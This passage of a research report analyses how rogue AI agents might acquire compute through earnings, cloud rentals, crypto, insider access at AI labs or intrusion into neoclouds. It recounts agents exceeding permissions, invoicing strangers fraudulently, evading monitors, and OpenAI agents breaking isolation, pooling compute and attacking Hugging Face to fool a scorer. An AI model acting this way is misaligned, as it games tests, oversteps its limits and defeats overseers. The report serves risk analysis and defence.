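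The model also leaves out takedowns. If the agent loses a fraction *d* of its servers each month before they earn anything, the monthly multiplier becomes (1 − *d*) × *r/c*. At *r/c* = 1.2, losing 17% of servers a month is enough to stop growth, so even occasional shutdowns threaten an agent with thin margins. At *r/c* = 2, growth stops only when monthly losses reach 50%, so the agent could lose a third of its servers every month and still expand.

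### Competition for the same profits

If running an AI model on a rented server brought in twice what it cost, many companies would do it. They would rent more servers and cut prices until most of the profit was gone. They could also do the work more cheaply than a rogue agent. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Suppose competition pushes the price of AI work down to the costs of a company that pays $2.35. An equally efficient newcomer that pays $3 would then have an *r/c* of about 0.78 and would lose more than a fifth of its servers every month.

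The companies may also have a better model than the rogue agent. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2 from Anthropic for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an agent running on weaker weights would be selling worse work than its customers could get directly from Anthropic.

A rogue agent has no wages to pay and no shareholders to satisfy, which gives it an advantage over human freelancers, whose prices have to cover their living costs. Its advantage over a company that sells AI work is much smaller, because that company doesn't pay its models wages either. The agent saves what the company spends on staff and keeps as profit, and profit margins are already small in a competitive market.

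*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that an agent needs only a narrow specialty, or occasional profitable periods, to fund itself. This is plausible for survival but less so for growth. Markets always have unserved niches, and an agent can search for them continuously, but they are usually small. A niche worth $100,000 a month in total would support fewer than six servers, and an agent trying to reach 10,000 H100s would need more than 200 such niches.

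An agent that could do work no other system could do would be in a much stronger position, since nobody could undercut it. But recent leads haven't lasted long. Fable 5 had the best score on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, and by November both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had passed it. In four months, an agent that doubles its servers every month would go from one to 16. To reach 10,000 H100s in that time, it would need *r/c* of about 6. Recent leads were between companies that release a new model every few months, so they don't rule out a much larger one. A system far ahead of everything on sale might make money in ways nobody has tested, and the losses of today's AI café managers would be weak evidence of what it could earn.

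### Crime

Crime may stay profitable after honest work has stopped paying, because law-abiding companies don't compete for the proceeds of fraud. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent built to maximize revenue could drift toward illegal activity because it pays better, even if its developer didn't intend this. Alignment training could make this less likely, but according to the paper it probably wouldn't remove the pressure entirely.

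When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, an agent run by Bottleneck Labs, for sending too many messages, the agent began to invoice strangers for work it had never done. The invoices totaled $12,431. Another agent, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. None of this produced any revenue, but the company canceled the invoices immediately, so it is unknown how many people would have paid. If all of them had, the money would have rented one server for about three weeks.

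A large theft could bring in more money than any of the honest businesses above could earn in centuries. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That sum would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each. An agent that stole that much could start with thousands of servers, which would make the reinvestment model irrelevant. But police, exchanges and investigators would look for the money, and a thief who couldn't spend it without being found would gain very little compute.

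### Spending other people's money

An agent with delegated authority can start with far more than one server. If its principal has $263 million to spend, it can order a year's use of 10,000 H100s on the first day. Investors regularly fund years of losses at AI companies because they expect large profits later, so a company can rent compute for its AI long before the AI earns anything. This depends on whether the principal will keep paying and whether sellers will accept the agent's orders.

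## Renting and buying compute as a customer

Anyone with a payment card can rent a few AI chips within minutes, but an order for thousands usually involves a salesperson, a contract and a large upfront payment. Sellers seem to have designed most of their checks to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, not to find out whether the customer is human. The checks can still stop an AI, because it has no legal identity, no credit record and often no bank account.

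### Renting a few servers

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets quotas on how much an account can run at once. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for servers with Nvidia's data center chips, so a customer who wants even one has to request an increase. AWS may approve, partly approve or refuse the request, and its answer can take a couple of days. According to an answer in the AWS help forum thread *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, AWS approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones and may ask what the machines are for.

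AI probably writes some of these requests already. AWS publishes a prompt for startups that has an AI assistant collect the customer's requirements and prepare the request. Approval typically takes between 15 minutes and 48 hours.

Smaller companies often let new customers start with a few chips. Runpod caps a new account's spending at $80 an hour, according to its *Billing overview*. At $3 per H100-hour, that is enough to rent 26 H100s, or three eight-chip servers. The cap rises automatically as the account builds a history, and a customer who needs more immediately has to explain why to the support team. Customers pay in advance by card or cryptocurrency, or ask the sales team to set up invoicing for payments over $5,000. Runpod screens card payments with fraud-detection software from Stripe, a payments company. When a customer's balance reaches zero, Runpod stops their machines.

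Some sellers also verify who the customer is, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. According to *Verifying your account*, Latitude.sh limits what customers can do until they add a valid credit card and complete a further step, such as verification through Stripe Identity. Vultr relies more on what customers report about themselves. To request higher account limits, they fill in a form with their organization's size and intended use, and type a signature confirming that the answers are accurate. Fireworks requires a payment method on file before an account can use any chips for training jobs, then allows up to 32 each of Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300.

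On a marketplace, owners list individual machines for rent, and the company that runs the site handles accounts and payments. A customer gets a wider choice of machines but still has to pass that company's checks.

Default limits this low don't add up to a large amount of compute. If all 34 providers in EconoTimes' price survey had the same cap as Runpod, a customer with an account at each could rent about 900 H100s, less than a tenth of the 10,000 that count as "large" here.

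### Reserving a cluster

AWS has a separate system for reserving chips in advance, with far higher limits. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one reservation can cover up to 64 servers, and an organization can hold up to 256 on any one date. At eight chips per server, that is 2,048 chips, or about 5,100 H100e if they were all B300s, roughly half of a "large" amount. Reservations can last up to six months, as AWS (2026) announced for its US government regions, and some can start within half an hour.

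The customer has to pay for the whole period upfront and can't cancel. AWS releases the reservation if the payment hasn't gone through within 12 hours. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists rates of $14.04 an hour for a B300 in most regions and $4.72 to $5.19 for an H100, which were due for an update in October 2026. At those rates, 2,048 B300s would cost about $4.8 million for a week and $126 million for six months.

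The chips also have to be available. AWS doesn't offer 64-server reservations for every type of chip in every region, and few customers are likely to find 2,048 B300s open on the same dates. Still, an established company could plausibly reserve hundreds of chips in an afternoon. A new customer would need a way to pay millions of dollars at once, and a bank would probably ask questions before approving the payment.

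The neocloud Lambda has gone back to involving staff in sales it had fully automated, at least for its listed clusters. When it launched self-service clusters in July 2024, it advertised "no humans in the loop" and a two-week minimum rental. Lambda's *On-demand, datacenter-scale AI compute* offered 16 to 512 GPUs within minutes, without quotas or sales meetings. Clusters now go above 2,000 GPUs and Lambda still calls them self-serve, but its *AI cloud pricing* directs customers to "Talk to our team", even for 16 B200s at $9.86 per GPU-hour. The chip shortage may explain the change, since a seller with more demand than supply can choose its customers.

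The table compares these routes, counting each B200 or B300 as 2.5 H100e.

| Route | Most available without negotiation | In H100e | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, on demand | None until AWS raises the quota | 0 | An approved request |
| Runpod | $80 of compute an hour | 26 | A prepaid balance |
| Fireworks, training jobs only | 96 chips | 190 | A payment method and credits |
| AWS, reserved | 2,048 chips | 2,000–5,100 | Full payment upfront |
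| Lambda cluster | None listed | – | A conversation with the sales team |

Getting 10,000 H100e through any of these routes requires negotiating with people who will ask who is paying, what the chips are for and whether the money will last for the whole contract.

### Buying hardware

Someone who buys machines doesn't need a cloud account, but has to find somewhere to put them. An eight-chip H100 server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary home or office circuit can supply. Owners without their own data center usually place such a server in a *colocation* center, which rents out space, power and cooling. Like a cloud company, the colocation center will want a contract and can switch the server off.

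One server is a manageable purchase for a small company. Ten thousand H100e would need about 12 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, based on Epoch AI's figures for the data center in Abilene. The chips would also take months to arrive. The seller has to comply with US export controls, so it has reason to ask where the chips are going and who will use them. People then have to receive the servers, install them and replace the parts that fail.

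For a rogue agent, buying is therefore slower than renting and involves more people. It makes more sense for an AI backed by a company that expects to use the chips for years.

### Contracts and delegated authority

Only people and legal entities such as companies can be parties to a contract. An AI system is neither, so it can't legally own money, sign a lease or sue. This hardly matters when a website takes an order for one server, because the payment goes through anyway. But if a provider closes a rogue agent's account and keeps the prepaid balance, the agent can't go to court to get the money back.

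Legal standing matters from the start for a large order, because someone with authority has to sign and the seller wants a customer it can sue for the remaining rent. The seller's lenders want the same. They would consider a five-year lease with an AI that has no legal existence nearly worthless as security, even if the AI had paid every bill so far.

An AI agent with delegated authority avoids this problem because the person or company it acts for becomes the customer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for the people who use it even if none of them has looked at the terms. Companies can also be held responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's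 suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

In November 2026, Higgsfield launched a service that rents out computers with Nvidia chips through ChatGPT and Claude, from just under $3.50 an hour. Users connect their Higgsfield account to the chatbot, tell it which computer they want and agree to pay, according to Pereira (2026), in *Can't Afford an Expensive GPU?*. Some agents can spend money without waiting for such approval. One with access to its operator's AWS account ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*.

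An agent acting for a large company can also use the company's existing quotas, and its order may look the same to the seller as an employee's. The company remains the legal customer, though, and can normally end the rental.

### Payments made by machines

*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent has no identity as a natural person, which makes ordinary banking difficult. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a bank, because anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. The paper also cites x402 and AP2, two newer systems that solve different problems, as examples of how machines could make payments without a person taking part.

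x402 takes its name from 402, the web's long-neglected status code for "Payment Required". When a program requests something that costs money, the server replies with this code, the price and instructions for payment. The program sends the request again with a signed payment attached, usually in a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The server verifies the payment and delivers what the program asked for. The program doesn't need a card, and it need not have opened an account with the seller.

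Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives a merchant evidence that a person authorized an agent's purchase. The person signs a digital *mandate* that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms. The agent can complete the purchase later, even if the person is away, and can pay by ordinary card. AP2 therefore helps agents with delegated authority but does little for a rogue agent, since nobody has signed a mandate for it.

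Neither system makes sellers offer AI chips to anonymous customers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* names two services as accepting cryptocurrency for inference, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, but both sell access to models, so their customers control no hardware. The paper also mentions cloud services that take cryptocurrency, but some of the better-known ones attach conditions. Runpod asks customers to complete any required KYC check before their first cryptocurrency payment. DigitalOcean's *Billing Release Notes* announced support for cryptocurrency wallets in December 2025, but not for all customers or in all locations.

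Cryptocurrency payments are normally final, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later and get the money back. A seller who only wants to avoid unpaid bills could therefore reasonably ask fewer questions of a customer who pays in cryptocurrency. But a seller who also worries about hacking, sanctions or damage to its reputation still has reason to find out who the customer is. Spending limits and chip shortages don't depend on the form of payment.

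### Servers that rent more servers

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a group of servers designed to pay their own rent and buy more servers. They share freely licensed videos over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Each is a small *virtual private server*, which is a portion of a larger physical machine, and has its own Bitcoin wallet. A person sets up the first server. After that, a program on each server makes decisions by applying fixed rules every 12 hours, without using a language model.

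If a server has less than two days of rent left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time. A server with enough money can also rent and set up a new one, its "child", as long as the parent would still have enough afterward to cover

60 × (1 + *c*) days

of its own rent. The value *c*, which Dogariu and Pouwelse call caution, is between 0.35 and 0.9. The first server has a *c* of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days of rent in reserve. Each child gets 40% of the Bitcoin its parent has left after paying for it, along with a slightly altered value of *c*. The designers expected cautious servers to survive better in hard times and less cautious ones to multiply faster in good times.

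Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual program on simulations of the Bitcoin payment network and a marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin. Starting with €10,000, the group grew to 33 servers before it ran out of money on day 153. In a second test with simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, as 268 started and 190 expired. The less cautious servers multiplied faster when income was high, as expected, but the more cautious ones didn't survive better when income stopped.

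This is good evidence that simple software can handle the routine work of paying rent, deciding when to expand and setting up a new machine. It is much weaker evidence that such a group could support itself, because the income in the longer test was simulated, and earning income has been the hardest part for agents in real businesses. A simulated marketplace also can't show whether a real one would keep selling to a growing group of servers with no owner.

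People also kept more control than the design's aims might suggest, because every server checks for new code once a minute and installs it automatically. Whoever controls the code can therefore change or stop the whole group. Dogariu and Pouwelse say this is useful during development and mention work on a voting system to decide which changes the servers accept.

The results don't carry over easily to AI, because sharing videos needs little processing power and small servers are cheap and plentiful. Under the same rules, an agent renting an eight-chip H100 server for about $17,500 a month would need to keep about $52,000 in reserve after paying for a second server. The €10,000 that produced 33 small servers would have run one H100 server for less than three weeks and could not have paid for another. AI chips can also sell out, as they did in spring 2026, which could stop a group of AI agents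 from growing even if they all had money.

### Is identity still the main obstacle?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that the technology an agent would need to support itself already exists, including wallets, automated deployment and cloud services that take cryptocurrency. On this view, an agent with enough income could rent new machines without anyone's permission.

A December 2026 TechCrunch report puts more weight on the obstacles. Its Ukrainian version, *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* ("The biggest obstacle to the development of AI is paying for compute") (Сизов, 2026), describes finding and paying for compute as a surprisingly mundane barrier that may be holding back the spread of rogue agents. But the researchers in the report expect the need for money and identity checks only to delay these agents. Matthew Gray, who works on technical governance at the Machine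 Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that people might not notice such an agent until it was too late.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much compute the agent wants. The optimists about permissionless rental are probably right about one small ordinary server. Whether an agent could rent an AI server depends on the seller, but with $17,500 a month it has a reasonable chance of finding one willing to rent to it. Gray's warning fits this scale best, because sellers handle many small orders automatically and an order for a single eight-chip server would not stand out.

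At 10,000 H100e, identity is a much bigger obstacle than the method of payment. An agent with $66 million in Bitcoin could cover a typical advance payment on a one-year lease, but it would still need a legal customer to sign the contract and be liable for the remaining $197 million. Offering to pay everything upfront would remove the credit risk, but the seller would have good reason to suspect that an anonymous customer with a quarter of a billion dollars in cryptocurrency had stolen it.

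Lack of money is still a bigger constraint than identity checks for most rogue agents. An agent that can't earn enough to pay for its compute will fail even if no seller checks who it is, and the record of AI-run businesses so far suggests that most agents can't earn that much. Identity checks matter most for an agent that has stolen a large sum or become unusually good at earning money.

### Which barriers weaken as AI improves

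Checks that rely on convincing written answers are likely to weaken the most. A capable model can already describe a plausible business and reply to a salesperson's emails. Sellers can also use AI to examine applications, so better models won't necessarily favor the applicant. But a typed signature on a form offers little protection against a dishonest person or AI.

Payment history is harder to get quickly. If a seller raises an account's limit only after months of paid bills, a more capable agent has to wait as long as a less capable one. This requirement is a good defense against growth within weeks, but a much weaker one against an agent that can pay its bills for a year.

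To be creditworthy, a customer needs assets and someone a court can hold responsible. Becoming more intelligent doesn't give an AI either of these, though it could make the AI better at persuading people to provide them. A person might knowingly sign contracts for an AI in return for part of its income. That would solve the AI's lack of legal standing, but the person could take the money, end the contract or go to the police, so the AI would not be fully free of human control.

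The physical limits will probably change least as AI improves. Better AI can find a supplier faster, but it can't get a server overnight when delivery takes six months, and somebody still has to connect the servers to power. Large orders will also stand out as long as few customers can afford them.

The barrier most likely to fall soon is sellers' ability to treat an order as suspicious just because software placed it. AWS already publishes instructions that help AI coding assistants work with its servers, and more companies will presumably let agents rent machines as part of ordinary work. Sellers will then have to ask whether an agent is acting within its authority, which perhaps only the person or company it works for will know. Governments have considered requiring stricter identity checks for cloud customers, but even a perfect check would not stop a misbehaving agent from using a company's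 account, because it would correctly identify the company as the customer.

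## Compute reached through an employer's systems or by intrusion

The largest source of compute within an AI agent's reach may be the systems it already works on. A company that develops AI has already paid for its chips, installed them and given its agents ways to use them, so an agent there doesn't have to find customers, sign a contract or wait for delivery. An agent without such an employer could try to break into other people's computers, which also takes no money.

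### Working inside an AI company

The four largest AI developers were each using about a million H100e or more at the end of 2025, so 10,000 H100e is at most about 1% of any one developer's use. Someone inside one of these companies could get that much just by getting the *job scheduler*, the program that assigns a cluster's chips to waiting jobs, to accept one very large job.

Agents can often submit jobs too. They usually work with the tools and permissions of the employee who started them, including ways to start jobs in the cloud, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026) from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk. Many people at technology companies also let their agents act without approving each step, because the agents get more done that way.

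An employee's access is usually much smaller than the company's. A researcher who can start a job on one server can't necessarily start one on a thousand, and an agent with that researcher's permissions has the same limit. Large jobs are also hard to hide when chips are scarce. If an unapproved job took 10,000 H100e, somebody else's work would probably have to wait, and that person would ask why. A job on eight H100e would be hard to notice at a company with a million, because it would use only 1/125,000 of the total.

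Starting a job doesn't give an agent a copy of its own weights to run on the employer's computers. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, published the most systematic study of these risks, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies use them. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

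METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the results of six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges that METR used to test agents' abilities. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent's actions.

METR found that agents had a modest motive for getting extra compute, to finish their tasks. Developers train models to finish tasks and usually limit how much compute they can use, so having more makes success more likely. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it had to use was out of credit. Opus 4.6 searched online for a free model and used that instead. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or exceeded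 their permissions, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This fits the weaker form of the instrumental convergence argument, in which an agent wants a resource because its current task requires it.

METR also examined the companies' safeguards. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. A model would find it hard to hide its plans as Rein did, because the most advanced models still had to reason through difficult tasks in text that people and other models can read.

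METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. An agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could reach. At Anthropic, that was enough for about one copy of a frontier model, and Rein estimated that the company would discover a model doing anything meaningful within days, or at most weeks. If one copy needs a single eight-chip server, two weeks of server time is worth about $8,000 at $3 per H100-hour. Even if it needs ten servers, that time is worth only about $80,000.

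METR judged that agents could not hide a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one running while the company seriously tried to shut it down. Companies keep many separate records, including bills, logins and network traffic, and a larger deployment creates more of them. An investigator may need only one record that is inconsistent with the rest. The agents METR tested made obvious mistakes. When Rein gave Anthropic's best models 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of them effective, the models were barely better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

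The finding about small deployments is well supported for Anthropic but less certain for the other three companies, where nobody from METR tested the monitoring from inside. The reassuring finding about large deployments depends on the company noticing something and starting to look. It also applies to models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

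### Overspending and seeking resources

Agents already use more compute than their owners intended, though some of the best-documented cases look like simple waste. In one such case, an agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a member of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practice running internet infrastructure. The operator had asked the agent to join and index the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS access would expire.

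The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment. It then ran its setup instructions repeatedly, and each run created another set. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), and other people estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent's servers were ordinary ones without AI chips, but the original bill would have rented about 90 H100s for a day, if the account had been allowed that many.

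*Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much more expensive failure, in which Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding job for Claude that overshot its budget by 860% and didn't work. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That money would have rented about 160 H100s for the whole period. This suggests how much compute can be misspent unnoticed at a very large company, though the amount is far below 10,000 H100s.

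METR rates incidents on two scales that help distinguish poor judgment from an attempt to gain resources. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, which includes acquiring or using resources not meant for it. Deceptiveness is what the agent did to avoid detection. The DN42 agent would score low on both, since it had permission to use the AWS account, introduced itself to the network's administrators as "a friendly AI agent" and openly asked them for help. Opus 4.6 would score higher for overreach because it knew that its instructions called for a different model.

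The same act can belong in either category. Suppose an agent on a shared cluster cancels other agents' jobs. If it mistook the jobs for leftovers of its own, it was careless. If it knew whose they were and cancelled them to free up chips for its own task, it took resources from others. If it then altered the records, it would be hard to call it anything but rogue. The other agents lose the same amount of compute in each case, so the logs of what the agent did and why matter more than the size of the loss.

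A spending cap stops a wasteful agent, but one that persistently seeks compute may respond by looking for it elsewhere, as Opus 4.6 did harmlessly when its account ran out. Either way, the owner may learn of the problem late, because AWS's billing data can lag behind spending by up to 24 hours. AWS logs new server launches within minutes, so an owner who watches for launches can catch a runaway agent almost a day sooner than one who watches the bill.

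### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working together went much further. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software vulnerability. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for what followed, and it ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible.

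OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove unpublished information from the report.

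The dates below are from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and SemiAnalysis's timeline of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early signs of unauthorized messages and internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents caused, repairs the damage and later resumes testing |
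| July 8 | Agents start exchanging messages again |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| July 13 | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces it, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

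The agents were trying to pass a test, and within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of its tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had got the answer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not raise their scores.

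The incident is alarming as evidence about access. The agents gained administrator-level control of several Hugging Face clusters and, by July 19, of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week later. Two months earlier, METR had judged that a rogue deployment of significant size couldn't survive an active investigation. In July, OpenAI conducted no such investigation for the first eleven days, although Hugging Face found the intruders fairly quickly. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests.

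The agents also increased their computing power without acquiring any hardware. OpenAI had given each agent its own allowance for its own task. They pooled these allowances by working together, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] in METR's partly redacted version, handed out about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. An agent that gets hundreds of others to work on its project can use their compute for as long as they cooperate, without approval from a seller or scheduler.

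Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, login details and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them this goal, so their behavior is close to what Omohundro predicted. But other agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and declined to join, so copies of the same model in nearly the same situation did not all seek power.

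The incident provides very little evidence about whether agents could keep control of hardware. The agents' own model ran on chips that OpenAI managed, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy the model's weights or run it on the captured machines. It isn't clear that those machines would have been suitable. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, which suggests that the group depended heavily on the compute OpenAI was supplying. OpenAI could end the remaining runs itself. The agents recovered from the repairs of early July within days, but they were rebuilding a way to exchange messages, and rebuilding a lost cluster of AI chips would be far harder.

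The Institute for Security and Technology's description of the incident as unauthorized resource acquisition is therefore right about login details and pooled compute, but it doesn't mean that an AI seized a data center. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) similarly classifies breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other systems as things that have already happened, and full escape and infiltrating an organization from inside as still hypothetical.

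Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position between AI safety researchers, who have largely seen such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and the cybersecurity community. Both perspectives matter for the acquisition of compute, because better alignment might have kept the agents from trying to attack anyone and better isolation might have made their attacks fail. OpenAI later found that running the model with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, which gives some support to the point about alignment.

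### Neoclouds as targets

The software company MindStudio reports that Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, warned that the next agents to go rogue will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He said neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, and urged them to improve it substantially and companies with strong security models to help them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a broader warning that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

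The arithmetic supports Sutskever's target. If the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe together own less than CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e, they average fewer than 57,000 each. An intruder that controlled a fifth of an average neocloud's compute would have roughly 10,000 H100e. No other route would give a rogue agent with no money nearly that much within weeks. Even all of CoreWeave's compute, however, would be less than a million H100e.

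*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) also supports his view of neocloud security. It describes SemiAnalysis's tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. SemiAnalysis found serious weaknesses, some of which could have exposed one customer's data or machines to another. It reported them to the providers and either checked each repair itself or received written confirmation of it. Those weaknesses should therefore be gone, but they were often simple faults that the companies had left in place for a long time. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here, since it sells research on the industry and rates neoclouds, but providers had good reason to object to false findings, and most of the findings were easy to confirm.

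The large AI developers seem better protected than ordinary customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds, but leading labs generally rent whole machines and give the provider's staff only limited access. So a weakness at a neocloud doesn't automatically expose everything the neocloud owns. An intruder may well reach the smaller customers, who share machines, first.

In August, Nanos and colleagues said they had expected public records of software flaws to show AI transforming cybersecurity, but had found few signs of it. By November 30, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) was comparing the situation to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. It listed recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out AI chips, and at Fireworks, whose affected customers included Cursor, Notion and Uber. It linked the attacks on AI cloud providers and inference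 companies to Anthropic's efforts to stop others from training models on Claude's output. That is a human motive, and these attackers probably want access to models, not chips on which to run their own.

Stolen access to a model is also easier to use than stolen hardware. InfoQ describes a three-person company whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its login details and used $14,000 worth of Claude in a day. They didn't have to find a server, install anything on it or keep it running. A rogue agent that only needed more thinking time might do the same, without taking control of the chips.

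Taking over a neocloud's hardware would be much more conspicuous. At $3 per H100-hour, 10,000 H100e earn their owner about $720,000 a day, and most are already rented to customers who would notice if their work stopped. The owner can also cut the power, so a successful break-in might give an agent the chips only until somebody responded. Laboratory tests of self-replication don't measure how long a response would take, because they don't include an owner trying to regain control of the machine.

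## What acquired compute can run and how long it can be held

An agent that acquires 10,000 H100e must still run something on the chips and keep them long enough to benefit. The H100e measures peak speed, not how much memory the chips have or how fast data moves between them. Two holdings of 10,000 H100e can therefore differ by more than a factor of two in how many copies of a model they can run, and by even more in how well they can train one.

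### Memory, links and batches

A chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. If a model is too big for one chip, the operator splits it across several, whose combined memory must hold all the weights. Many large models now use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, called experts. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the experts.

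Once the model is split, the chips must exchange intermediate results at every layer for every token. They do this over very fast links within a server or within one of Nvidia's larger racks. Connections between servers in different racks are usually slower, which can leave chips idle while they wait for data.

The number of requests also affects how many tokens a server produces. To produce a token, the chips have to read from memory every weight the token uses. If they process many requests together, in a *batch*, one reading of the weights can serve several of them. A server that handles one request at a time therefore costs as much per hour as a busy one but produces far fewer tokens. A chip's *utilization* is the share of its capacity that does useful work. A company with thousands of customers can keep utilization high because it always has another request to add. An agent working alone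 has to supply all the requests itself, and its chips are idle whenever it waits for a web page to load or a program to finish.

### Running Kimi K3.1 Pro

An agent also needs access to model weights. AI companies guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released them in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 93 days behind the best proprietary models. A rogue agent that runs on Kimi can copy itself, but one that runs on Claude or GPT would have to steal its own weights or hand its work to a somewhat weaker model.

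Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage that follows the main training run, so it should need the same hardware as K3, which several companies have tested. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 896 experts. Each token uses 16 experts and about 104 billion parameters. At roughly four bits per parameter, the weights take 1,561 GB, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

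A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it can't run K3. Even a server with eight of the newer B200s falls about 25 GB short, according to the GPU rental company Spheron (2026). Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers. Twenty-four H100s would hold the weights, but the software has to divide the model into equal parts, and K3's dimensions aren't divisible by 24.

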